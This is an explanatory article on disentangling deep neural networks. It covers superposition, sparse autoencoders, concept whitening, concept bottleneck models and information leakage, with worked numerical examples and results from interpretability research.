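# Disentangling every layer of a deep network at once

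## What does it mean to disentangle a neural network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bedroom", through many intermediate steps. Disentangling the network means arranging or redescribing those steps so that each piece of information a person can name follows its own path. Anyone with access to a network can print every number it computes, but the numbers are unlabeled, and in an ordinary network the information about lamps, say, may be scattered over hundreds of them. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers represent, has mostly dealt with one step at a time. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of ten open problems, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) posed the larger task of making every step readable at once.

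### Layers, neurons and concepts

Each step is a layer. A layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training consists of adjusting the weights. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each number that comes out is the activation of one neuron, so a neuron is just one coordinate of a layer's output. (In a convolutional network, which scans an image with the same small set of weights at every position, the word stands for one channel: the whole map of responses that one set of weights produces.)

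Suppose a layer has 500 neurons. For each photograph, it produces 500 activations, which together define a point in a 500-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. This space is the layer's latent space. Rudin and colleagues draw an ideal version of it for a network that labels scenes, in which the axes line up with "lamp", "bed", "nightstand" and "curtain". A photograph then scores high on the lamp axis if and only if the network has detected something lamp-like in it. A person can then see, for example, that the network labels an image "bedroom" because the image contains a bed and a lamp.

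"Lamp" and "bed" are concepts, meaning properties of the input that a person can name. Concepts need not be objects; the weather in a scene and the material of a wall also count. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has a word for it. It is hard to define the term more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that seems too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Restricting the term to properties that people understand seems too narrow, since AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They instead treated a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated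 neuron, and they concede that this definition is slightly circular.

Most current work models a feature as a direction in latent space. If $x$ is the list of a layer's activations, the assumption is that

$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the present input. In the ideal bedroom network, the direction for "lamp" runs exactly along one neuron's axis. Nothing in the formula requires this, and a feature's direction may cut across many axes at once.

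### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In practice, a neuron often doesn't match a single concept. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work on image networks, in which one neuron fires strongly for both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Language models have them too, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the typical case as one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. An observer can then infer little about the input from the fact that the neuron is active.

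Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways, and the remedy depends on which one is at work. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the milder case with two features stored along the axes of two neurons. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The only problem is the choice of axes, because the two directions are still at right angles and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron with no information lost.

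The harder case is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. At least some feature directions must then overlap, and no rotation can give each feature its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) attributes this to the pigeonhole principle, which implies that some neurons must represent several features.

A layer can store features in superposition and still use them when the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, and the readout is nonlinear. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible example, which has two features and a single neuron. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0), and the neuron stores the difference $x = f_1 - f_2$. This is 1 when only the first feature is present and $-1$ when only the second is. A value of 0 usually means that neither is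 present, but it also occurs when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. If each feature appears on one input in twenty, both appear on one input in 400, and a ReLU readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained a toy network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because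 the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The toy results do not settle how much superposition large networks contain, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over. They do note that in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. This fits the toy results if deeper layers represent more specific, and therefore rarer, properties. If that pattern is general, the layers closest to the network's output are the most tangled.

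### The residual stream

The picture so far, with one layer feeding the next, fits image classifiers better than language models. Current language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as an encoding of the token. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP blocks, which contain most of the neurons, work on one token at a time. Both read from the stream and add their results back into it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything that earlier layers have added.

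The residual stream complicates the search for readable neurons because its axes have no special status. One could rotate the stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and obtain a network with identical behaviour, so it makes little sense to ask what a particular coordinate means. The stream also has to hold the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. For both reasons, an analyst who wants one axis per feature has to find new axes.

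### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a wide auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a network they leave unchanged. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the $d$ activations $x$ of a layer into a longer list $h$ of $n$ numbers, with $n$ greater than $d$:

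$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are tables of weights, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are constants that training also adjusts. Each entry of $h$ is a latent. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes to the rebuilt activations, so the columns together form a dictionary of candidate features. Training minimises

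$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which favours solutions that use few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. For example, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with four times as many latents as dimensions and allowed only 64 to be active at a time. "Sparse" refers to this small number of active latents on any one input. The activations $x$ can still be dense, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

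In the one-neuron example, an SAE with two latents, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, reconstructs $x$ perfectly on every input. It also separates the two features whenever only one is present. When both are present, $x$ is zero and so are both latents, so the SAE detects neither feature even though its reconstruction is still perfect.

Latents are also unlabeled, so someone has to inspect the inputs that activate each one and decide which concept, if any, it matches. Cirillo and colleagues warn that a concept of interest may have no matching latent.

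### Measuring the damage

An SAE never rebuilds a layer's activations exactly, so researchers need to know how much the errors matter. The obvious measure is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains, but it can be very misleading. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on a middle layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. Almost all of that variance lay along a single direction because of a few enormous activation values. Outside that direction, the same SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained.

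A more direct test is to put the rebuilt activations back into the network and measure how much its cross-entropy loss rises. For a language model, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a body of text, so lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that token, and at one quarter the loss is about 1.39. Delisle and Tan call the rise in loss after the replacement the "splice cost".

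Many papers report the result as a fraction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the share of loss recovered as

$$\frac{CE_{\mathrm{zero}} - CE_{\mathrm{recon}}}{CE_{\mathrm{zero}} - CE_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

where $CE_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $CE_{\mathrm{recon}}$ the loss with the rebuilt activations in place, and $CE_{\mathrm{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the layer's activations. A value of 1 means no damage, 0 means that the SAE is no better than zeros, and a negative value means that it is worse. The fraction can flatter, because zeroing a layer is often ruinous. Take invented losses of 3.0 for the clean model, 11.0 with zeros and 3.4 with the SAE. The share recovered is 95%, yet a rise of 0.4 means that the probability of the right token has typically fallen by about a third.

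Even a splice cost of zero would show only that the substitute preserves the model's outputs. Shi and colleagues rank this well below an account that correctly predicts what the network does under conditions the account was not fitted to. This stronger property is usually called faithfulness, meaning that the account matches the computation the network performs as well as its outputs.

### The disentanglement constraint

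Rudin and colleagues wrote before most of these tools existed, and they stated the goal as a constraint on neurons. For a concept $c$ and a neuron in layer $l$, they require

$$\mathrm{Signal}(c, \text{neuron}) = \mathrm{Signal}(c, l)$$

The left side is the signal about the concept $c$ that passes through the neuron, and the right side is the signal about $c$ that passes through the whole layer. If the two are equal, no other neuron in the layer carries any signal about $c$. The survey calls the signal a similarity but does not specify how to measure it, so each method has to supply its own measure.

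The constraint requires much more than a neuron that detects lamps. Switching off that neuron must also remove lamps from the network's reasoning. Even an excellent detector would fail this test if twenty other neurons also carried lamp information to the output. Training a separate lamp classifier and inserting it into the layer is not enough either, because the network may need only the lamp's light and not its body, and forcing it to recognise whole lamps could reduce its accuracy. The aim is to gather whatever information the network already uses about a concept into one place. The survey's main example of an attempt is concept whitening, a training method that aligns a layer's axes with chosen concepts.

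However, the constraint covers only the concepts on a chosen list. If "lamp" and "bed" each satisfy it with different neurons, the lamp neuron carries no information about beds, but it can still carry information about a concept that nobody listed. Superposition adds another problem, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of SAEs on a large language model, distinguishes the two traditions on this point. Work on disentanglement generally assumes no more features than dimensions, while dictionary methods such as SAEs assume more. One way to reconcile them is to use latents instead of neurons, so that each concept passes through its own axis in the wider list $h$. Cirillo and colleagues use "disentanglement" in this sense, for turning polysemantic signals into components with one meaning each. But the clean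 axes then belong to an auxiliary network that approximates the original, whereas Rudin and colleagues wanted them in the network itself.

"Disentangling" has a different meaning in older work on variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to generate data, such as images of faces, from a short list of random numbers. There, it means getting each number to control one independent factor behind the data, such as a person's age or pose. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal as separating these factors without supervision. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that this is impossible for arbitrary generative models without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

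That result does not rule out meeting the constraint Rudin and colleagues propose, because a person supplies the concepts. Their constraint also concerns how information travels through a network, and does not require the concepts to be statistically independent in the world. Beds and lamps tend to appear in the same rooms, which Rudin and colleagues suggest is one reason the generative methods fail on whole scenes. A classifier could still, in principle, send information about the two through separate neurons.

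### The problem as it stood in 2021

Rudin and colleagues divided supervised disentanglement into four sub-problems. One is to make a whole layer interpretable, including the neurons that no one has assigned to a concept. Another is to disentangle all of a network's neurons at once, which requires a comprehensive set of concepts and a hierarchy that places each concept in a suitable layer. A third is to choose good concepts for the domain, since the existing labels in a medical dataset, for example, may omit the property that the network relies on. The last is to make the mapping from concepts to output interpretable, because giving "bed" and "lamp" their own axes does not show how later layers combine them into "bedroom".

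On the second of these, they judged that existing methods tried to disentangle "at most a single layer", which left the meaning of neurons in the other layers unknown. They wrote that in July 2021, more than a year before Elhage and colleagues published their toy models and about two years before the first papers that applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Their judgement was about the methods of that time, and later evidence is needed to judge how much of it still holds.

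## How is one layer disentangled, and what does that leave unexplained?

Concept whitening is a training method that gives chosen concepts their own axes in one layer of an image classifier. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) designed it in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* to replace a batch normalisation layer, which shifts and rescales each channel so that all channels vary over a similar range. A concept whitening layer also removes the correlations between channels, then rotates the latent space until each chosen concept lies as close as possible to its own axis. Later layers use the rotated output, so the named axes are part of the network itself, unlike the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

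### Whitening the activations

The user supplies a set of example images for each concept. Chen and colleagues made theirs by cropping objects out of images in MS COCO, a dataset with boxes drawn around 80 kinds of object, such as people, beds and airplanes. The photographs used to train the network on its main task need no concept labels.

Averaging the activations of a concept's example images can fail to find the concept's direction in an ordinary layer. If all the activations lie far from the origin, the averages for every concept point in nearly the same direction. Centring the activations doesn't help if they are stretched along one direction, because the averages still tend to point along it even when the concepts have little in common.

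Suppose that a layer has two neurons, each with mean zero and variance one, and that their correlation is 0.8. The average bed image lies at (1.0, 0.6) and the average airplane image at (0.6, 1.0). The cosine similarity of these two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.88, so beds and airplanes look almost alike. But the variance of the activations is nine times as large along the diagonal where both neurons rise together as along the perpendicular diagonal. Dividing the activations along each diagonal by their standard deviation makes the variance equal in every direction, and the similarity of the two concepts falls to 0.28.

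Whitening does the same in all $d$ dimensions of a layer. If $Z$ is a table of activations with one column per sample, the whitened activations are

$$\psi(Z) = W(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^{\top}), \qquad W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of channels varies together. Afterwards, every channel has variance one and no two channels are correlated.

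Chen and colleagues treat every position in a channel's map of responses as a separate sample for whitening. To score an image on a concept, they reduce the map to a single number by taking the largest response in each small region and averaging those values.

### Rotating the axes towards concepts

Many different matrices $W$ satisfy the whitening condition, because a round cloud stays round however one turns it. Concept whitening uses this freedom to choose the axes. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that preserves lengths and angles, and let its columns $q_1, \dots, q_d$ be the new axes. For $k$ concepts with example sets $X_{c_1}, \dots, X_{c_k}$, the alignment objective is

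$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_{c_j}} q_j^{\top}\, \psi(\Phi(x;\theta)) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^{\top}Q = I$$

Here $\Phi$ is the part of the network before the whitening layer, $\theta$ is its weights, and $n_j$ is the number of examples of concept $j$. The inner sum divided by $n_j$ is the average activation of concept $j$'s examples along the axis assigned to it, and the condition on the right keeps the axes perpendicular. In the two-neuron example, the whitened averages for beds and airplanes are 74 degrees apart, so perpendicular axes cannot pass through both. The best rotation leaves each axis about 8 degrees from its concept's average.

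The network must also keep doing its main job, so training alternates between alignment and the ordinary classification objective

$$\min_{\theta,\,\omega,\,W,\,\mu} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(Q^{\top}\psi(\Phi(x_i;\theta));\,\omega),\; y_i\big)$$

where $g$ is the part of the network after the whitening layer, $\omega$ its weights, $y_i$ the correct label of image $x_i$, and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss. Each ordinary batch of images updates the weights and the whitening statistics while $Q$ stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the algorithm draws a batch of examples for each concept and updates $Q$ while everything else stays fixed.

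An ordinary gradient step on $Q$ would stretch and tilt the axes, so the algorithm uses a Cayley transform:

$$Q \leftarrow \left(I + \tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I - \tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)Q, \qquad A = GQ^{\top} - QG^{\top}$$

$G$ is the gradient of the alignment loss (the negative of the alignment objective), smoothed over recent updates, and $\eta$ is a step size that the algorithm searches for at each step. Because $A^{\top} = -A$, the matrix that multiplies $Q$ is always a rotation, so the axes stay perpendicular. Finding the best $Q$ is intractable in general, so the method takes small steps instead.

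The alignment step changes only $Q$, so it can gather concept information already in the layer but never trains the earlier layers to produce more. This fits the aim of gathering only what the network already uses.

Whitening requires the axes to be uncorrelated, which the disentanglement constraint does not. Chen and colleagues concede that this may be too strict, since some concepts, such as airplanes and skies, tend to appear together. For a single pair, the mismatch between axes and concepts can be small. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, elementary geometry allows two uncorrelated axes that each have a correlation of 0.97 with their own concept. For larger families of related concepts, Chen and colleagues suggest grouping the axes and allowing correlations only within each group.

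### Accuracy and separation

In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested the method on Places365, a large collection of photographs labelled by type of scene. They took four trained networks, replaced one batch normalisation layer in each, and trained them for one more pass through the data. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the network's top prediction was correct.

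| Network | Original | With one concept whitening layer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

The whitened figures are averages over five runs, each with three concepts drawn at random from the 80, and over different positions for the replaced layer. Raising the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Rudin and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the concept whitening paper, later cited that paper as part of their evidence that interpretable networks need not lose accuracy. The table supports that claim for networks with one altered layer and a handful of named axes, but the experiments included no network with two altered layers.

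To measure separation, the researchers trained a ResNet18 with seven concepts in its sixteenth layer. They computed the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts and divided it by the average for images of the same concept. A ratio near 1 means a bed image resembles an airplane image about as much as another bed image. The ratio averaged 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 in the whitened one. Before this division, the similarity between different concepts was about 0.74 in the standard network and 0.05 in the whitened one.

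These figures also imply that images of the same concept are not very similar after whitening. If the ratio is 0.35 and the similarity between concepts is 0.05, the similarity within a concept is about 0.14, compared with roughly 0.8 in the standard network. Whitening gives equal weight to all 512 directions, most of which have nothing to do with the concept, so two images of beds can have similar values on the "bed" axis and differ on nearly all the others. The concepts are well separated, but the named axis captures a small part of what the layer represents about any one image.

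The separation doesn't come from concept labels alone. For a third network in the same experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the ordinary batch normalisation layer and added a loss that trained seven of its channels to classify the seven concepts. The ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.85. So a layer can have channels trained to detect each concept while the representations of different concepts still largely overlap.

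### Concept bottlenecks and information leakage

Concept bottleneck models rely on concept classification alone. One part of the network scores a list of concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the final answer from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied the design to knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and to photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The models predicted concepts accurately and were competitive on the final tasks. A doctor who sees that a model has missed a bone spur can correct that score and have the model recompute the diagnosis.

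Every neuron in the bottleneck has a name, and all the information that reaches the answer passes through it. The layer still fails to satisfy the disentanglement constraint, because a concept score can carry more information than the concept.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. The correct value of both concepts was then "no" for every image, so these values held no information about the answer, and a predictor that used only them should have been right half the time. The researchers trained the concept part of the network first, without reference to the odd-or-even task, and froze it. The second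 part then learned to predict odd or even from the two concept scores with 69% accuracy.

The scores were probabilities, and a probability can vary even when the answer is always "no". The "is a 4" score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and different digits lie at different distances. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this score correlated at −0.72 with the direction along which the images vary most, and the "is a 5" score at −0.67, so the two concept neurons were passing on coarse information about the image. That direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

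This is information leakage, and it gives one way to measure the "signal" that Rudin and colleagues left undefined. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the network's representation of it, and $Y$ the final label, the representation leaks information about the task when

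$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In the digit experiment the right side is zero, so any accuracy above chance is leakage. Replacing $Y$ with another concept $C_j$ gives the condition for leakage between concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, from a minimal one, which keeps no other information. Leakage occurs because training a neuron to predict a concept rewards sufficiency but does not enforce minimality.

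A natural remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on, since *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to the unrounded scores. Rounding helps, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers can be informative even when the questions are meaningless. They divided images of four digits with 100 random boundaries and treated each boundary as a concept. The yes-or-no values predicted odd or even with 78% accuracy, compared with 92% for the unrounded scores. Accurate prediction from a list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that those concepts matter to the task.

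Leakage also undermines the corrections that make bottleneck models attractive. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) compared two bottleneck models with similar concept and task accuracy. The first model's concept scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, while the second's could take any value. Correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the first model's answers but worsened the second's. The second model leaked more, so overwriting one concept's score apparently disturbed information about other concepts.

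### Do whitened layers leak?

Whitening removes correlations between axes, but this isn't enough to prevent leakage, because uncorrelated quantities can still be strongly dependent. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be $-1$, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ have zero correlation, even though $x$ completely determines $x^2$.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested a small whitened network on the digits 1 to 6. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but none with "is a 3". They then trained a separate network to predict each of the three concepts from the full map of responses on a single axis. Its accuracy was over 95% for every concept on every axis, aligned or not. Always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, because each concept covers one digit in six. The alignment procedure scores each axis by a single number summarizing its map, but later layers receive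 the whole map, which also contained information about the other digits.

By this measure the disentanglement constraint fails, since the signal about "is a 2" passes through every axis, not just its own. However, the whitened layer had only eight channels, and Mahinpei and colleagues chose a training run in which both axes matched their concepts well, unlike in most runs. A wide layer in a large network might behave better or worse.

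Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison using the oracle impurity score. For each concept axis, they trained a small network to predict every concept from that axis alone, then compared the results with predictions made from the true concept labels. If bed labels predict lamp labels because beds and lamps share rooms, a "bed" axis is not penalized for predicting lamps equally well. The score is 0 when the axes hold exactly the same information as the labels, and 1 in the worst case. On synthetic data with a few known concepts, such as the shape and position of simple objects, bottleneck models consistently had the lowest impurity. Concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that receive no concept labels. This held even when the researchers reduced each whitened map to one number, so the extra information in the maps cannot fully explain the impurity.

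The result appears to reverse the earlier comparison, in which whitening separated concepts far better than a classification loss did, but the two comparisons used different tests. Cosine similarity measures whether the average directions of two concepts overlap, while the impurity score measures whether any nonlinear readout can recover one concept from another's axis. The impurity score is closer to the disentanglement constraint, which refers to all the signal about a concept, but only small synthetic datasets support the new ranking of the two methods.

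### Is leakage always a fault?

In the 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether leakage should be eliminated. He argues that lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and that a model limited to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. He trained models to identify birds using only 22 concepts instead of the usual 112. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model, which added 500 unlabeled neurons to the 22 named ones, identified 73.3%. The two models recognised the concepts almost equally well.

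The hybrid model also responded properly to corrections, because its training included an extra objective that replaces the concept scores with their true values and penalises the model if it still predicts the wrong species. This encourages the model to use the named neurons for the named concepts and to keep the remaining information elsewhere. When Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five most heavily weighted neurons for each species, the hybrid model and the strict one shared 4.3 of them on average. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, which is not significantly different.

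These results make a good case that the named concepts can still be used despite leakage, but they are less encouraging for explaining the whole layer. The hybrid model's extra 26 percentage points depend on 500 unnamed neurons, which make up most of the layer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but considers them useful. That is reasonable for a doctor who wants to correct one concept, but partial explanations don't meet the requirement to make every neuron interpretable.

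Another line of work leaves the network unchanged and improves the directions that an analyst uses to read it. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) started with directions for 40 facial attributes in an existing network. Attributes that often occur together, such as neckties and moustaches, had similar directions. The researchers adjusted all the directions jointly, penalizing every pair that was not perpendicular. The directions became almost perfectly perpendicular, with little loss in how well each one detected its attribute. When the researchers added "necktie" to a face in an image generator, the original direction also introduced moustaches and glasses, but the adjusted one mostly did not. However, the method does not change the network's activations, so later layers can still use necktie information from anywhere in the layer. The tests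 on image classifiers were again limited to a single layer, the last convolutional one.

### How much of the network has a name?

The sixteenth layer of ResNet18 has 512 channels, and Chen and colleagues gave names to seven of its axes, which is 1.4% of the layer. The standard ResNet18 has one initial convolutional layer with 64 channels, followed by four layers each with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels:

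$$64 + 4 \times (64 + 128 + 256 + 512) = 3904$$

This total leaves out the few convolutions on the shortcut paths that carry information around blocks of layers. Seven named axes are about 0.2% of the total. A complete set of 512 concepts for the sixteenth layer would cover only 13% of the network's axes. Placing seven concepts in each of the 17 layers at once would name 119 axes, or 3%.

The count is crude because it treats all channels as equally important. An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that some unnamed channels can matter more than named ones. They trained a whitened network to decide whether skin lesions were malignant, and named two of its 512 axes after the patient's age and the lesion's size. To measure an axis's importance, they shuffled its values among the test images and recorded how much the network's loss rose. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference.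 Size ranked at about the third quartile, so roughly 128 axes mattered more. The most important axis seemed to respond to the lesion's border, which was not one of the named concepts.

### The unconstrained axes

The alignment objective contains only the $k$ axes that have concepts. The gradient for every other axis is zero, so those axes move only as far as needed to stay perpendicular to the concept axes. With seven concepts in 512 dimensions, any rotation of the remaining 505 axes among themselves leaves the alignment objective unchanged.

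Specifying a rotation in 512 dimensions takes $512 \times 511 / 2 = 130{,}816$ numbers. After seven axes are assigned to the seven concepts, the other 505 dimensions can still be rotated freely, and specifying that rotation takes $505 \times 504 / 2 = 127{,}260$ numbers. The seven concepts therefore determine under 3% of the choice of axes. The rest depends on the initial state of $Q$ and on randomness in training, so there is no reason to expect the unnamed axes to match single concepts. Those axes may also carry information about the seven concepts, as they did in the digit experiment.

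### The layers before and after

An "airplane" axis in layer 16 shows that the network represents something like an airplane by that point, but not how the previous fifteen layers built that representation. Chen and colleagues moved the whitening layer to different depths and found that early layers represent airplanes by cruder properties, such as a pale object against blue. But they had to train a separate network for each depth, so their results cannot show how the activations on one layer's axis produce those on the next layer's axis.

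Bottleneck models have the same gap. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined concept neurons with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a prediction. It found that accurate concept neurons did not necessarily rely on the part of the image that shows the concept. For example, a neuron for wing colour might predict the colour correctly from the bird's surroundings, and inspecting the bottleneck alone would not reveal this.

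The layers after the named axes are also unexplained. The shuffling test shows that the "airplane" axis matters for recognising an airfield and makes almost no difference to recognising a bedroom. It measures how much the output depends on a concept, but not how later layers combine that concept with others. Bottleneck models can do better, because the second part of the network can be a single weighted sum that a person can read directly, but leakage makes the weights unreliable. In the whitened digit network, which had to decide whether a digit was less than 4, "is a 1" and "is a 2" were equally important, but the final weights on their axes were 0.874 and 0.056.

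Chen and colleagues described concept whitening as a way to gain some insight into what a network is doing, not as a full account of its computations, which would need more constraints and make the network less flexible.

### Labels for every neuron

Another option is to label the neurons a network already has, since training it to use named axes covers so little of it. For image networks, Network Dissection finds the regions of many images in which a channel is most active, compares them with regions that annotators have marked as lamps, trees or other concepts, and assigns the channel the concept that overlaps best. Automated description methods replace the fixed list of concepts with a language model, which takes the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short description of what they share. Either method can run on every neuron in every layer, so all 3,904 channels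 of ResNet18 could have a label.

Labeling individual neurons covers a layer without disentangling it, because a label describes the inputs that activate a neuron but not where else the same information travels. Chen and colleagues make this criticism, and they compared single neurons with their own whitened axes. For each of 14 concepts, they found the channel in an ordinary layer that best distinguished images of that concept from images of the 79 others. The whitened axis generally distinguished them better.

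They scored this comparison by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen image without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. When a concept is rare, AUC can make a label look better than it is. Suppose 100 images in 10,000 contain a lamp, and a neuron is active on 90 of them and on 495 of the others. Its AUC is 0.925, yet 85% of the images that activate it contain no lamp. A high AUC for one concept also doesn't rule out other concepts on the same axis. The two aligned axes in the whitened digit network had AUCs above 0.9 for their own digits, but the full maps on those axes revealed the other digits as well.

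A neuron can also work as a control for a concept even when its own activation is mediocre evidence that the concept is present. In his 2026 experiments on birds, Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 neurons in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network to 22 concepts, without training them to predict those concepts. During training, he set the neurons to the true concept values and penalised wrong answers about the species. Setting the neurons correctly at test time then improved the network's answers. When he did not set them, their activations detected the concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81.

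Labelling also treats individual neurons as the units to explain. A feature spread across many neurons, as features in superposition are, gets no label of its own, and each neuron that carries part of it gets a label that fits poorly. If the vocabulary is fixed, the method must choose the closest available concept, even when the list lacks the property that activates the neuron.

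## Can anyone write down a complete set of concepts?

Whether a complete list of concepts is possible depends on whether it must cover every concept a person could name, every concept a task requires, or every feature the network uses. A list can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Suppose a network tells photographs of bedrooms from photographs of kitchens. The concepts "bed" and "cooker" may be enough for the task, although they leave out thousands of things a person could name, such as windows and floor tiles. Now suppose all the kitchen photographs came from one camera, whose lens darkens the corners, and the network recognises kitchens only by their dark corners. "Bed" and "cooker" are still enough for the task, but they don't describe how the network recognises kitchens. A list containing only "dark corners" would describe that, but it wouldn't help anyone recognise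 a kitchen photographed with another camera. A list of everything nameable would include beds, cookers and dark corners, but it could still miss a pattern that the network uses and nobody has a word for.

Rudin and colleagues combine two of these standards. They want to understand all the information that flows through the neurons in terms of a comprehensive set of concepts that people can interpret. Such a set exists only if people can name everything the network uses. In materials science, for example, a network may use geometric patterns that scientists have not yet defined to predict whether a material blocks waves of certain frequencies.

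### Lists that people write

Concept whitening and similar methods need examples of every concept, so training takes more computation as concepts are added. The algorithm described earlier draws one batch of examples per concept after every 20 ordinary batches, so seven concepts add about a third of a batch for each ordinary one. A concept for each of 500 neurons would add 25 batches for each ordinary one, and a concept for each of ResNet18's 3,904 channels would add 195. Rudin and colleagues suggested loading a small random subset of the concepts at each step, but no method did this when they wrote.

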